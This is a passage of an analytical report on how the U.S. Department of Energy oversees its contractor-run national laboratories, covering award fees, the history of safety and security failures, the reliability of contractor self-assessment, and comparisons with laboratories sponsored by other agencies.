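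The council's committee asked for examples of this and received none. The laboratory directors convinced the committee that their main aim was still to serve the public interest. The directors could be expected to say that, but many of the scientists disliked the new contracts and had every reason to supply examples. Their failure to do so is real evidence against a large effect. It is weaker evidence against a gradual one, because research ideas that nobody pursued are hard to cite as examples. The committee warned that science could deteriorate if the fees grew too high or the criteria discouraged experiments and innovation.

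The higher fees clearly reduced the money available for research, because the laboratories had to pay them out of their existing budgets. At Livermore, the increase was about $35 million in fiscal year 2011, roughly 3 percent of DOE's spending on science and engineering there. The new contracts also raised pension costs and, at Los Alamos, added a state tax that the university had not had to pay. The committee concluded that the contracts had left less money for science and engineering, but it did not think the fee was the main cause of the laboratories' financial problems.

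Recent ratings suggest that the award fee is a weak incentive in an ordinary year. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* lists awards of 89 percent of the maximum fee at Los Alamos, 91 percent at Livermore and 92 percent at Sandia. Four other NNSA sites received about 92 percent. The contractors may have performed about equally well, or NNSA may be reluctant to draw distinctions. Either way, the award fee worked much like a fixed fee of about 90 percent of the maximum, except that both sides spent time on the evaluation. Incentives tied to clearly defined milestones can produce very different results, as at the Savannah River Site, where the contractor earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million from them.

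Fermilab shows how hard it is to tell whether a lower fee improves performance. Its poor ratings in 2024 cost the contractor about $1 million, and its grades for leadership and project management rose from C+ to B the next year. But a new contractor took over in January 2025, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the fee.

The commission offered only one case as evidence that fixed fees work. Around 2009, NASA switched its contract for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory from an incentive fee to a fixed one. The laboratory's staff told the commission that this had reduced the bureaucracy of the yearly fee process. Their main incentive to perform well was that NASA could raise or lower their research funding.

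That is weak support for changing 16 contracts. It rests on the opinion of people who no longer had to go through the evaluation, and the laboratory's director sat on the commission. The commission gave no figures for staff time, costs or mission success before and after the change. The staff's account makes it plausible that a fixed fee saves paperwork, but it can't show whether the laboratory did better work or whether NASA lost any useful control.

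### The case for keeping award fees

Since DOE reimburses costs even when the work goes badly, an award fee lets it punish poor performance without the disruption of replacing the contractor. The fee can also encourage things the panels wanted. Livermore's leadership goal, for example, covers its contractor assurance system, and NNSA criticized incomplete self-assessments in the 2025 evaluation.

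The strongest example of a penalty is Los Alamos in fiscal year 2014, when a waste drum from the laboratory burst in an underground repository. The contractor, Los Alamos National Security, earned none of its $40 million award fee and received only the $6.2 million base. The commission's table gives $63.4 million as the total available, although the two parts add up to $46.2 million, so the contractor lost between $40 million and $57 million. The loss was large, but it is harder to know whether it made the laboratory safer. Los Alamos National Security stopped running the laboratory on November 1, 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* contract page, and Triad National Security runs it now.

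DOE may not need an award fee to penalize a laboratory heavily for a serious failure. Berkeley's plan refers to a separate contract clause, titled "Conditional Payment of Fee, Profit, and Other Incentives", which lets DOE reduce a fee after failures in safety, environmental protection or the handling of classified information. DOE could combine a clause like this with a fixed fee, and so keep the threat of a large penalty without tying money to its grades for everything else. The commission asked for something similar when it proposed a wider range of consequences alongside the fixed fee.

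### Did DOE adopt fixed fees?

DOE has mostly kept award fees. The partial exception was Sandia's 2017 contract, for which DOE offered bidders a larger fixed fee and a smaller incentive fee. But NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Sandia still describes an award-fee contract, as does its 2025 report for Los Alamos.

The Office of Science still uses its yearly evaluations to set fees, including in recent contracts. The Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for Fermilab's new contractor includes a performance-based fee, as does its *Section J Appendix B* for the Thomas Jefferson laboratory. Idaho, which belongs to neither NNSA nor the Office of Science, also has one under the department's *FY 2026 INL Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. The NNSA laboratories, the Office of Science laboratories and Idaho make up 14 of the 16 contractor-run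 laboratories. It is less clear whether the other two, NREL and Savannah River National Laboratory, have performance-based fees.

The Augustine–Mies panel had also recommended fixed fees for all of NNSA's sites. In 2020, the National Academies found that NNSA had adopted few of the panel's contract proposals. DOE had put considerable work into new model contracts for its laboratories, but only SLAC had signed one, and the Academies heard that DOE staff had resisted using them elsewhere.

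## Why did oversight grow, and was it warranted?

DOE staff who resisted less restrictive contracts could cite a long record of contractor failures. Since the late 1980s, contractors at DOE sites have broken environmental law, mishandled secrets, injured workers and let intruders reach a building full of bomb-grade uranium. GAO and DOE's inspector general investigated many of these cases and often concluded that federal officials had supervised the contractors badly. Over the same decades, panels complained that DOE micromanaged its contractors.

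### Pollution, accidents and costs around 1990

In June 1989, federal agents looking for evidence of environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International, which ran the plant for DOE, later pleaded guilty to several environmental crimes. Energy Secretary James Watkins sent inspection groups, nicknamed Tiger Teams, to DOE's plants and laboratories.

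The scrutiny covered safety, security and contracting as well as the environment, and extended to every DOE laboratory. It came as the Cold War was ending and people were questioning what the weapons sites were for. The National Academies concluded that the weapons sites began to put compliance ahead of their mission, that morale fell, and that managers learned to avoid risks instead of managing them. In the Academies' view, the sites were still recovering in 2020.

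Congress and its auditors also worried about money. In January 1990, GAO named DOE's contract management as one of 14 areas of government especially vulnerable to fraud and waste. A Senate subcommittee surveyed the government's research centers and complained in 1992 of an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" of cost and auditing controls. It wanted tighter control of overhead and fees, a separate budget line for each center, and a review of DOE's reliance on audits the centers carried out themselves. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Policies and Procedures for the Designation and Continuation* (1993) reported that DOE had extended 18 of its 19 research center contracts without competition since 1988. DOE did not appear to have procedures to ensure that the centers were cost-effective.

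In May 1993, the Secretary of Energy told a House subcommittee that DOE was not adequately in control of its contractors. Less than two years later, Galvin's task force complained that DOE controlled them so closely that they ran the labs mostly in name. The secretary was talking about costs and accountability, while many of the task force's anecdotes concerned safety rules and paperwork. Both complaints could be true, since DOE could require defensive driving lessons without knowing whether it was paying too much for research.

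### Espionage and a new agency

In the late 1990s, the government suspected that China had obtained secrets about an American warhead, and investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. They never established that he had passed anything to China. But he had copied classified weapons data onto unsecured computers and tapes, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of the 59 charges against him.

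A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman reported on the weapons laboratories in June 1999. The board described DOE's management of them as "science at its best" but "security at its worst", according to GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Gaffigan, 2012). The board blamed "organizational disarray, managerial neglect" and a culture of arrogance, and wanted a new organization with a clear mission, less bureaucracy and much simpler lines of authority.

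Congress responded by creating NNSA. The secretary and deputy secretary could still direct it through its administrator, but other DOE officials could no longer give orders to its staff. The reform was meant to simplify authority, but it gave the weapons laboratories a second source of rules, because DOE's directives still applied and NNSA's administrator could now issue separate policies. GAO found in *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2012) that DOE and NNSA had struggled to work out how the new agency should operate, partly because they had no useful model for it.

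The affair exposed a real weakness, since a scientist had been able to take weapons data out of a secure system. But reorganizing headquarters seems unlikely to have stopped him.

### Los Alamos stops work

In July 2004, Los Alamos could not account for two classified computer disks. That month, a laser also partially blinded an undergraduate there who was not wearing the required eye protection. The laboratory's director halted nearly all work. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that the inventory was wrong. GAO found that the shutdown had affected almost all of the laboratory's most important programs, though they recovered, and that nobody could say with confidence how much it had cost.

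Although the missing disks were a false alarm, the laboratories did have a safety problem. Gaffigan reported nearly 60 serious accidents or near misses at the three weapons laboratories from 2000 to 2007. They included radiation exposures, inhalation of toxic vapors and electric shocks, but no deaths. After reviewing nearly 100 reports on safety at the laboratories, GAO identified three main causes: lax attitudes toward safety procedures, the laboratories' failure to find and fix problems, and inadequate oversight by NNSA's site offices.

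The contractors were responsible for the first two of these and for the shutdown, which a laboratory director ordered, though under heavy pressure from Washington. GAO credited NNSA with many improvements afterward, but said it needed better oversight to make them last.

### The break-in at Y-12

By early 2010, some DOE leaders had accepted that the department was interfering too much. That March, the deputy secretary announced a revision of DOE's safety and security directives to give contractors more flexibility. In February 2011, NNSA told its field offices to rely more on contractor assurance, under which contractors check their own work, and to concentrate federal staff on the greatest risks and the weakest performers. NNSA hoped this would let it shrink.

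On July 28, 2012, three antinuclear protesters cut through three fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and defaced a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of failures. A camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. Another camera showed the protesters, but the officer operating it did not notice them. Guards heard hammering on the outside wall and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive took a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender.

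The inspector general blamed the guards, the contractors and the federal overseers. Federal officials at the site knew that broken security equipment was piling up, but believed that under contractor assurance they could no longer demand repairs if the contractor had recorded the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. One said that officials had instructions not to evaluate "how" the contractors did their work, only whether they accomplished the mission.

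This was close to the division of labor the panels wanted, applied to protecting weapons material. It was also a misreading of NNSA's policy. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013), NNSA had said it would keep checking individual actions in nuclear and other high-hazard work. The policy was less reckless than the way staff applied it, but NNSA was responsible for making sure they understood it.

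Other causes had little to do with contractor autonomy. NNSA had hired one company to run the plant and its security equipment and another to supply the guards, and the two companies' priorities conflicted. Officials had left out a barrier around the uranium building, and some of them said this was for budget reasons. After NNSA told the plant to plan for a smaller security budget, the guard contractor stopped nightly patrols inside the site.

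NNSA quickly put the guards under the plant's main contractor and demanded that the contractor explain why its contract should not be terminated. The plant reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began adding fortifications. The guard who had taken the protesters' surrender lost his job within two weeks. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the one who had apprehended them. The effects beyond Tennessee included the cancellation of the Mission First reforms and the long security inspection at Idaho.

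The break-in did not immediately end the lax practices. In August, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard's patrol vehicle, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Security Magazine reported that the inspector general partly attributed the leak to NNSA's "eyes on, hands off" approach to contractors.

### A drum bursts underground

In February 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, and released radiation. Workers had packed nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture reacted. Investigators faulted the contractors and the federal offices that supervised them. The repository did not accept waste again until 2017, and DOE tightened the rules on what any of its sites could send there.

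Los Alamos's contractor lost its whole award fee for the year, but the new rules also applied to sites that had done nothing wrong. A general rule made sense because any site that packed waste could have made the same chemical mistake, although it looks like an erosion of autonomy by the 2015 commission's standard. That standard works better for failures of management or honesty than for newly discovered hazards.

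### Why rules accumulate

These events suggest that rules are easier to add than to remove. After a failure at one site, DOE writes a rule for every site. Officials can expect blame for an accident but not for the slow loss of research time, so nobody has much reason to remove the rule later.

A hypothetical rule that takes 500 hours a year at each of 16 laboratories, at $100 an hour, costs $800,000 a year. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point, it prevents an average loss of only $100,000 a year, so DOE should drop it. But the official who drops it receives none of the savings, and if the accident happens, investigators will ask who removed the rule.

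Contractors say that DOE's requirements have accumulated over time. In Physics Today's *Can a trusting relationship between DOE and its labs be restored?* (2017), William Madia, the Stanford vice president responsible for SLAC, said that laboratory contracts could run to 600 pages or more, compared with as few as 30 three decades earlier. SLAC's contract contained three clauses on buying American goods and two conflicting clauses on fees. Madia said that officials had added provisions year after year without reviewing the contracts as a whole. Kimberly Budil of the University of California complained about a 93-page order on emergency management that DOE issued in August 2016, in the middle of its reforms. The order specified which responders needed training and how many exercises to hold.

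Duplicate clauses are good evidence of neglect, because no concern about risk could justify three versions of the same clause. The evidence about officials' motives is weaker. Contractor staff told the National Academies that they expected to be blamed for problems, but they weren't describing the federal officials who write the rules. Those officials are sometimes lenient. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015) reports that the official who set NNSA's fees raised one contractor's score above the recommended level in the 2012 evaluations and waived the minimum score for another, so that both could receive contract extensions. An official who feared only blame would have had little reason to do either, especially in the year of the Y-12 break-in.

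### When DOE removed rules

DOE has withdrawn rules several times, so they do not only accumulate. A revision that began in 2010 streamlined or eliminated many safety and security directives. To write SLAC's new contract in 2016, a team from Stanford, SLAC and DOE spent ten months reviewing 223 DOE orders line by line. At Fermilab, DOE relaxed about six of the most burdensome orders without changing the contract. It also dropped most of its approval requirements for conference travel.

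Even GAO has eased its criticism where it saw progress. GAO removed the Office of Science from its High Risk List in 2009, and in 2013 it limited the remaining concern to contracts and projects worth at least $750 million, according to its report *Department of Energy* (2016).

DOE can therefore overcome the tendency that the mechanism describes. In 2010 and 2016, a secretary or deputy secretary pushed for the change, which a lower official could not easily have done alone. SLAC and Fermilab do mostly open research, so removing a purchasing rule there carries little risk of a disaster. At the weapons sites, a serious failure occurred within about two years of the 2010 and 2011 reforms.

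DOE also removed rules without measuring their effects, much as it had added them. GAO found in April 2012 that the benefits of the directive reform were unclear because DOE had not determined whether the old directives were burdensome. Gaffigan also objected that the reform made NNSA's site offices, rather than DOE's independent inspectors, responsible for ensuring that problems the inspectors found were corrected. The site offices were also responsible for keeping work on budget and on schedule, which gave them a reason to demand less of the contractor.

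### The auditors' diagnosis

GAO knew about the panels' complaints but rejected their explanation. In *Oversight of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, testimony given before the Y-12 break-in, GAO agreed that micromanagement wasted federal staff time but said NNSA's problems resulted from ineffective rather than excessive oversight. GAO's Gaffigan repeated this to Congress six weeks after the break-in. POGO's *'Extensive' Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such a Bad Idea* noted that a House defense bill then pending would have weakened federal oversight of the nuclear sites.

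The costs of NNSA's construction projects supported GAO's case. The approvals and milestones did not keep two major projects on budget. Gaffigan reported that the estimate for a uranium processing facility at Y-12 rose nearly sevenfold in seven years, reaching at least $4.2 billion and possibly $6.5 billion by 2011. The estimate for a plutonium research facility at Los Alamos rose from less than $1 billion in 2005 to between $3.7 billion and $5.8 billion in 2010, and the project fell at least eight years behind schedule.

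GAO remains concerned about contractor oversight. Exchange Monitor's *GAO 2025 High Risk Update Cites Progress for DOE Nuclear Cleanup* (2025) reported that NNSA and DOE's Office of Environmental Management were both still on GAO's High Risk List, though the cleanup office had made some progress. In *DOE Project Streamlining* (July 2026), GAO said it had been reporting inadequate oversight of these contractors for more than 30 years and warned that new delegations of project approval could reduce oversight further.

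Overseers argue that the government pays even when the work goes badly, and that workers and the public bear most of the danger from an accident. A contractor's ratings depend partly on its own reports, so it has a reason to report fewer problems or to call them minor. If contractors do this, the government has to check for problems itself.

### How well do contractors check themselves?

The evidence that contractors miss or understate problems is fairly strong. Managers at Sandia had assessed their own safety management 240 times since 2006, and only three of those assessments found problems serious enough to require a formal correction plan. Outside reviews over roughly the same period found numerous serious and repeated weaknesses, so the low count probably wasn't just a sign that Sandia was very safe. The DOE Office of Inspector General concluded that Sandia had not given its managers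 the tools or training to assess themselves properly.

NNSA's own assessments were not much better. In June 2011, it had certified that Y-12's contractor assurance system fully met expectations, and a headquarters official described the systems at Y-12 and Sandia as "highly performing". However, the inspector general's audit found no material problems with the system at the Nevada test site.

GAO's 2015 review examined how NNSA decided which of these systems it could trust. Five of the seven field offices had complete procedures for judging a system's maturity, but they used different methods and rating scales. The other two had no such procedures. NNSA had stopped reviewing the field offices' approaches because the reviews were ineffective, and it did not replace them. It also began a study of whether the field offices had enough staff but never finished it. Some NNSA staff told GAO that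 contractors were not always critical enough of themselves, according to a newspaper story reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group.

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) found similar problems with contractors at three cleanup sites: Idaho, Los Alamos, and Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. The Idaho and Los Alamos contractors clean up old waste and do not run the national laboratories there. GAO did not choose the three to represent all DOE contractors. But the Office of Environmental Management relies on the same kind of assurance system under the same DOE order.

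The order requires federal officials to evaluate whether each system is effective, but it doesn't define "effective" or give measurable criteria. The field offices at Hanford and Idaho judged their contractors' systems effective anyway, and GAO could not determine how they reached that conclusion. At Hanford, the contractor's own review of 33 issues from its two most serious categories found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. Consistent with the overseers' argument, a review that the Los Alamos contractor commissioned found that employees were reluctant to record problems and that managers pressed them to classify problems as minor.

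The Idaho contractor recorded 15 events over eight months in which workers risked excessive radiation exposure, for example by not wearing their dosimeters. An Idaho official saw this as an example of an assurance system exposing a worrying trend. GAO pointed out that one could also call the system ineffective, because the problem occurred 15 times before anyone identified the trend. Without a definition of "effective", DOE could not say which view was right. Opinions also differed in a small survey by a contractors' group in March 2026, in which most of the contractor staff who replied called their systems "effective", while most of the DOE staff said "somewhat effective".

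In 2024, DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments reported that contractors had inadequately handled a quarter of the roughly 4,000 issues it sampled at nine sites. Four contractors had classified hundreds of safety violations and deficiencies as optional improvements or suggestions, so they acted late or not at all. Because contractors mishandled so many issues, their own systems cannot safely be the only check on nuclear work.

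### Too much checking, or the wrong kind?

Oversight can be both excessive and ineffective, because the number of checks is a poor measure of whether they find the dangerous problems. Suppose a site has 1,000 things to inspect, and ten of them are dangerous. An office that inspects 200 at random will find two of the ten on average. A second office picks out the 100 items it judges riskiest, which include eight of the ten, and inspects 50 of those at random. It will find four on average, twice as many as the first office, with a quarter of the inspections.

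Y-12 had plenty of monitoring. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out how the failures together affected the site's security. Two months before the break-in, federal inspectors tested the alarm system and found a high probability that it would detect intruders. The alarms went off during the break-in, but the guards failed to respond properly. More inspections would not have helped much, because Y-12's federal officials already had enough information but thought they lacked the authority to act on it.

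The burst drum is a clearer case of failure despite heavy checking. Los Alamos packed it in December 2013, during a fiscal year in which the laboratory underwent more than 600 external and internal assessments. Some of those took place after the accident, probably because of it, but the laboratory was already used to that much inspection when it sent out the dangerous mixture.

Headquarters checked the cleanup sites too little. The Office of Environmental Management has not carried out its planned assessments of field offices since 2020. Its headquarters tracked 64 issues across all its sites in 2024 and 2025, while the Hanford contractor alone identified 2,734 in fiscal year 2024. None of the 64 were at Idaho, and headquarters did not know about the 15 radiation events there. Contractors produced a great deal of information, but headquarters did not use it to find patterns.

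Both sides relied on skewed samples. GAO and the inspector general often investigate because of an accident, an overrun or a committee's concern, and after an accident it is easy to find a check that might have prevented it. They are less likely to notice lightly supervised laboratories that had no accidents, or experiments that scientists abandoned because of the paperwork. The panels relied heavily on people who had to follow the rules. Comparing accident rates under light and heavy oversight would help, but DOE supervises its most dangerous sites most closely, so a simple comparison would make oversight look harmful.

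The available evidence favors the overseers on nuclear operations, the protection of weapons material and large construction projects, where failures were serious and contractors' reports proved unreliable. The Y-12 break-in shows that federal staff must be free to step in when a contractor leaves a security camera broken for six months. None of these failures justifies duplicating contract clauses or making laboratories get federal approval to send staff to conferences or hire an accountant.

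It also weakens the panels' preferred remedy, which was to let contractor assurance systems replace much of the federal inspection. The 2015 commission asked for these systems to be validated, but DOE has still not decided what makes one valid. In 2022, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board criticized the lack of consistent criteria, and DOE agreed that new ones were needed. In January 2026, officials at the cleanup office's headquarters knew of no concrete steps to develop them. That August, GAO recommended that the office define effectiveness and set measurable criteria, and DOE agreed.

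## Do laboratories with other sponsors keep more freedom?

Failures at DOE's nuclear sites gave federal officials good reason to watch them closely, but some of the control may come from DOE's own habits. Secrecy could also be a cause. So could contractor operation itself, if a government that pays outsiders to run a laboratory always ends up managing them. Laboratories that lack one or more of these features help narrow down the cause.

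### Two overseers in one department

The three NNSA laboratories and the ten Office of Science laboratories belong to the same department and have the same type of contract. The 2015 commission judged in its technical volume that the Office of Science laboratories and their site offices made the best use of contractor assurance, followed by the applied energy laboratories and then the NNSA laboratories, with exceptions at both ends of the ranking.

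Argonne, an Office of Science laboratory, kept its overseers' trust through a period of poor performance. Its radiation protection program had repeatedly broken federal rules since before 2005, and traditional oversight had not fixed the problems. The site office, the laboratory and the University of Chicago worked through them together, and site office staff helped DOE's enforcement officials understand the progress. Some people at headquarters took the violations as proof that contractor assurance had failed. The program eventually complied, and the site office cut back its oversight. The people who credited contractor assurance with these results had been on site at the time, so they were partly praising their own work.

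Planning was also more cooperative under the Office of Science, which draws up long-term plans with its laboratories. But the laboratories were often absent when the office discussed its overall direction, priorities and funding. In its comments on the draft report, included in the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories' *Summary of Written Public Comments*, Pacific Northwest disputed that the relationship between the office and its laboratories was broken. It saw no value in a new annual operating plan and wanted all of DOE to adopt the Office of Science's process. A laboratory has reasons to be polite about its overseer in public, but the plan Pacific Northwest rejected was meant to give it more freedom.

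NNSA's laboratories had more rules to follow than the Office of Science's. Of the 104 DOE directives that set requirements for contractors in 2015, NNSA had written 25 and the Office of Science had written five. NNSA also had 19 policies and supplemental directives for its own sites. The Office of Science laboratories were less free in one respect, because the White House budget office released their money quarter by quarter, which it did not do with weapons money.

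The NNSA field offices were much larger than the Office of Science's site offices, but most of that difference disappears after adjusting for laboratory size. Dividing the commission's staff counts by the laboratories' total budgets gives 3.9 overseers per $100 million for the three NNSA laboratories combined and 3.6 for the ten Office of Science laboratories. Per thousand laboratory employees, the figures are 9.5 and 8.5. Sandia had fewer overseers relative to its budget than Brookhaven, whose relationship with its site office the commission praised. The commission warned against judging an office by its size alone, because how its staff apply the rules and treat the contractor matters more.

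These figures leave out the regional support centers. NNSA's center in Albuquerque had 921 staff, and the Office of Science's had 281. Counting all of them would raise the totals to about 18 staff per $100 million for NNSA and 9 for the Office of Science. But many support center staff did payroll and contract processing, and the Albuquerque center was also a branch of NNSA headquarters, so the true gap is probably between the estimates with and without the centers.

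Besides doing more dangerous and secret work, NNSA's laboratories have to coordinate with the plants that make weapon parts. But two cases suggest that authority over dangerous work can still be delegated. Idaho, which runs nuclear reactors for DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy, had one of the best relationships with its site office. Making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, is among the most hazardous and secret jobs, yet the National Academies reported in 2020 that NNSA had given Los Alamos clear latitude over how to establish production.

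### Overseers at other agencies

In its executive volume, published by the DOE Office of Science, the commission also wrote that many DOE site offices had substantially more federal overseers than other agencies' research centers did. The numbers are in its technical volume.

Three of the outside laboratories are especially useful for comparison. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Air Force. Johns Hopkins University runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, whose main sponsor is the Navy. The table groups them with DOE laboratories of roughly similar size, because even a small laboratory needs a few overseers, which makes it look heavily supervised relative to its budget.

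| Laboratory | Overseen by | Federal overseers | Budget | Overseers per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | NNSA | 83 | $1.45 billion | 5.7 |
| Oak Ridge | Office of Science | 40 | $1.3 billion | 3.1 |
| JPL | NASA | 31 | $1.67 billion | 1.9 |
| Pacific Northwest | Office of Science | 34 | $910 million | 3.7 |
| Lincoln | Air Force | 0–2 | $952 million | 0–0.2 |
| Brookhaven | Office of Science | 27 | $580 million | 4.7 |
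| Applied Physics Laboratory | Navy | 10.5 | $510 million | 2.1 |

In every group, the DOE laboratories had more overseers than the laboratory with another sponsor. The gap ranged from modest, between Oak Ridge and JPL, to very large, between Pacific Northwest and Lincoln. At Lincoln's highest rate, Livermore would have had three federal overseers instead of 83.

The figures are rough. The outside laboratories supplied their own counts and may not have counted the same kinds of staff. The commission gave Brookhaven's budget as $770 million in another table, which would lower its ratio to 3.5. The counts also date from 2014 and 2015. DOE has since changed some of its rules, most recently in August 2026 with an update meant to streamline oversight (Edwards 2026, *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*).

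DOE's site offices also do work that other agencies may leave to someone else. They act as landlords for laboratories on federal land, and DOE regulates much of the safety at its own sites. Outside DOE, ordinary safety regulators presumably do more of the safety work, and their inspectors would not appear in the table. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who employs the inspectors rather than how much freedom the laboratory has.

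### How NASA hands over money

JPL is the commission's main example of a better relationship, partly because of its fixed fee and partly because of how NASA funds it. Congress restricts NASA's budget much as it restricts DOE's. NASA has to notify Congress, and in practice get its approval, before moving money among missions, themes and certain groups of projects. But JPL officials told the commission that NASA gave them money for whole programs instead of dividing it among small projects. They drew up their operating plans with NASA headquarters, which also kept some money in reserve for surprises, so they rarely needed to ask for a transfer.

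The commission contrasted this with the B61 bomb program and its nearly 650 funding increments. Its detailed comparison, however, was with the International Space Station, whose program office is at Johnson Space Center, a center run by NASA's own employees. The example is good evidence that NASA trusts its program managers with large sums, but it can't show that NASA trusts contractors more than DOE does. The JPL officials' account is more relevant, although their director sat on the commission.

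JPL's work also differs from NNSA's because JPL does not design nuclear weapons and most of its science is open. The B61 program combined research with factory production at several sites, so a delay at one could disrupt the others. That gives NNSA a reason to track the work closely, but it probably does not justify tracking it in 650 pieces.

### Secret work without nuclear weapons

Lincoln is the most useful comparison because it shares the NNSA laboratories' secrecy but not their nuclear material. It develops and prototypes military technology, much of it classified. Its budget was larger than that of most Office of Science laboratories, and the Congressional Research Service classes it, like the DOE laboratories, as a government-owned research center run by a contractor. If secrecy alone required a large federal office on site, Lincoln should have had one.

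But Lincoln was not free of federal control. The Defense Department must approve all of an FFRDC's work before it goes on contract. This approval mostly governs what the laboratory does, which the government was always supposed to control, and it does not require officials on site to watch the work. Lincoln also reported 72 external assessments in fiscal year 2014, about as many as Brookhaven, although almost none of the inspectors had an office there.

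Those inspections may have been less demanding. The National Academy of Public Administration found the outside reviews at Lincoln, JPL and four other centers less extensive and intrusive than those at many DOE laboratories, where site offices carried out inspections in addition to those by other bodies. But its example of a DOE laboratory was Livermore, which was unusually heavily inspected.

The Defense Department also depends much less on its research centers than DOE does. In fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, 65 percent of DOE's research and development money went to FFRDCs, compared with 15.5 percent at NASA and 2.5 percent at the Defense Department. A scandal at Lincoln would embarrass the Air Force, but it would not raise doubts about how the Defense Department does most of its research, as a scandal at Los Alamos does for DOE. DOE and Congress therefore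 have more reason to worry about DOE's laboratories.

The Applied Physics Laboratory, by contrast, is a *university-affiliated research center*, a type of organization that only the Defense Department and its military services sponsor. Such a center must belong to a university and include education in its mission. Like an FFRDC, it has a long-term relationship with its sponsor, but it can compete more freely for public and private contracts. The sponsoring service oversees it, and unlike an FFRDC, it does not need department-wide approval for each piece of work. Johns Hopkins also owns the laboratory's campus, so the Navy has fewer responsibilities as a landlord.

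These differences make the Applied Physics Laboratory freer than Lincoln in choosing its work. The staffing figures are not evidence that it was also freer in how it did the work, since it had more federal overseers than Lincoln despite its smaller budget.

### The laboratory without a contractor

The National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) is the only DOE national laboratory run by federal employees, so comparing it with the others can help show what a contractor adds. The commission recommended separating NETL's researchers from the much larger operation that manages DOE's fossil energy programs and contracts. The researchers would remain federal employees at first, but DOE would consider hiring a contractor to run the research operation. The commission expected this to bring stronger ties with universities, better recruitment and more consistent research.

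This recommendation implies that the contractor-run laboratories had lost some autonomy but kept a good deal of it. The commission argued that DOE had undermined the flexibility contractors were supposed to provide, but it also thought NETL suffered from not having that flexibility.

Unions representing NETL's federal employees in Oregon and Pennsylvania objected to the draft report, as did the West Virginia AFL-CIO. They argued that federal researchers could judge private companies' technology without commercial bias, and that companies shared information with NETL because they did not see it as a competitor. NETL could also take part in the government's internal reviews of proposed energy regulations. The unions pointed to the 41 R&D 100 Awards for new technologies that NETL had won since 2000. They also complained that the commission had assumed, without trying to justify it, that contractor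 operation was better.

The three letters are nearly identical in places, so they amount to one argument. The unions also had members' jobs to protect. Some of their points are weaker than they look. An FFRDC must also be objective and may not compete with private firms, so NETL would not necessarily lose its neutrality under a contractor. Under the commission's plan, the federal staff who stayed outside the research unit could still review regulations. NETL's federal researchers had earned nearly half of the awards, a respectable record for a small research operation, but a technology prize is a poor measure of the rest of its research.

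The complaint about the unproven assumption is harder to answer, because NETL's other duties could also explain its weaker research. The commission's most specific evidence also weakens the case for a contractor. A collaboration with nearby universities had significantly improved NETL's research quality and productivity, as measured by journal publications, until it ended in 2014. NETL was under federal management at the time, so it could have built stronger university ties without changing who ran the laboratory. In its final report, the commission acknowledged the local opposition and asked DOE to weigh the pros and cons carefully before making any change.

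### Narrowing down the cause

Having a contractor run a laboratory does not by itself lead to heavy supervision. MIT, Caltech and Johns Hopkins all run laboratories for the government with far fewer federal overseers than Livermore has. The choice of contractor doesn't seem to explain much either. The University of California ran Lawrence Berkeley by itself and was a partner in running Los Alamos, but Berkeley had 2.6 overseers per $100 million and Los Alamos had 3.9.

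Secrecy alone is also an unlikely explanation, if Lincoln's figures are roughly right. Evidence from Idaho and Argonne suggests that radioactive hazards alone are an unlikely explanation too, but it is weaker. It concerns trust, and Idaho's federal office also served as a support center, so its staff is hard to compare.

DOE's habits are hard to separate from the demands of nuclear weapons work, because no other agency has a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. Nobody knows whether NASA or the Air Force would supervise Livermore more lightly. DOE's own Office of Science does not oversee a weapons-design laboratory either. Another agency might also have added overseers after security scandals like those at Los Alamos.

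A better test would compare ordinary business decisions, which carry similar risks everywhere. Around 2011, DOE's laboratory directors complained that some field offices insisted on approving the salaries of a contractor's top three executives, according to the National Academy of Public Administration. The directors also wanted fewer federal approvals for large purchases and foreign travel. If MIT could make the same decisions at Lincoln without asking the Air Force, DOE's nuclear weapons work could not justify requiring approval. The commission counted Lincoln's overseers and inspections, but its comparison did not cover which decisions needed the overseers' consent.

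## Has management freedom been given back, and with what result?

DOE has several times stopped requiring its approval for purchases, salaries and other ordinary business. These changes are a better test of the panels' argument than comparisons with Lincoln or JPL, because the sponsor and the work stayed the same while the rules changed. However, DOE rarely measured the results.

### The Kansas City plant

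Efforts to loosen oversight began in 2002, but in 2006 the head of NNSA thought they were moving too slowly and picked one site, the Kansas City plant in Missouri, to go further. Honeywell makes non-nuclear weapon parts there. The plant isn't a laboratory, but it became the usual model for light oversight of nuclear weapons sites.

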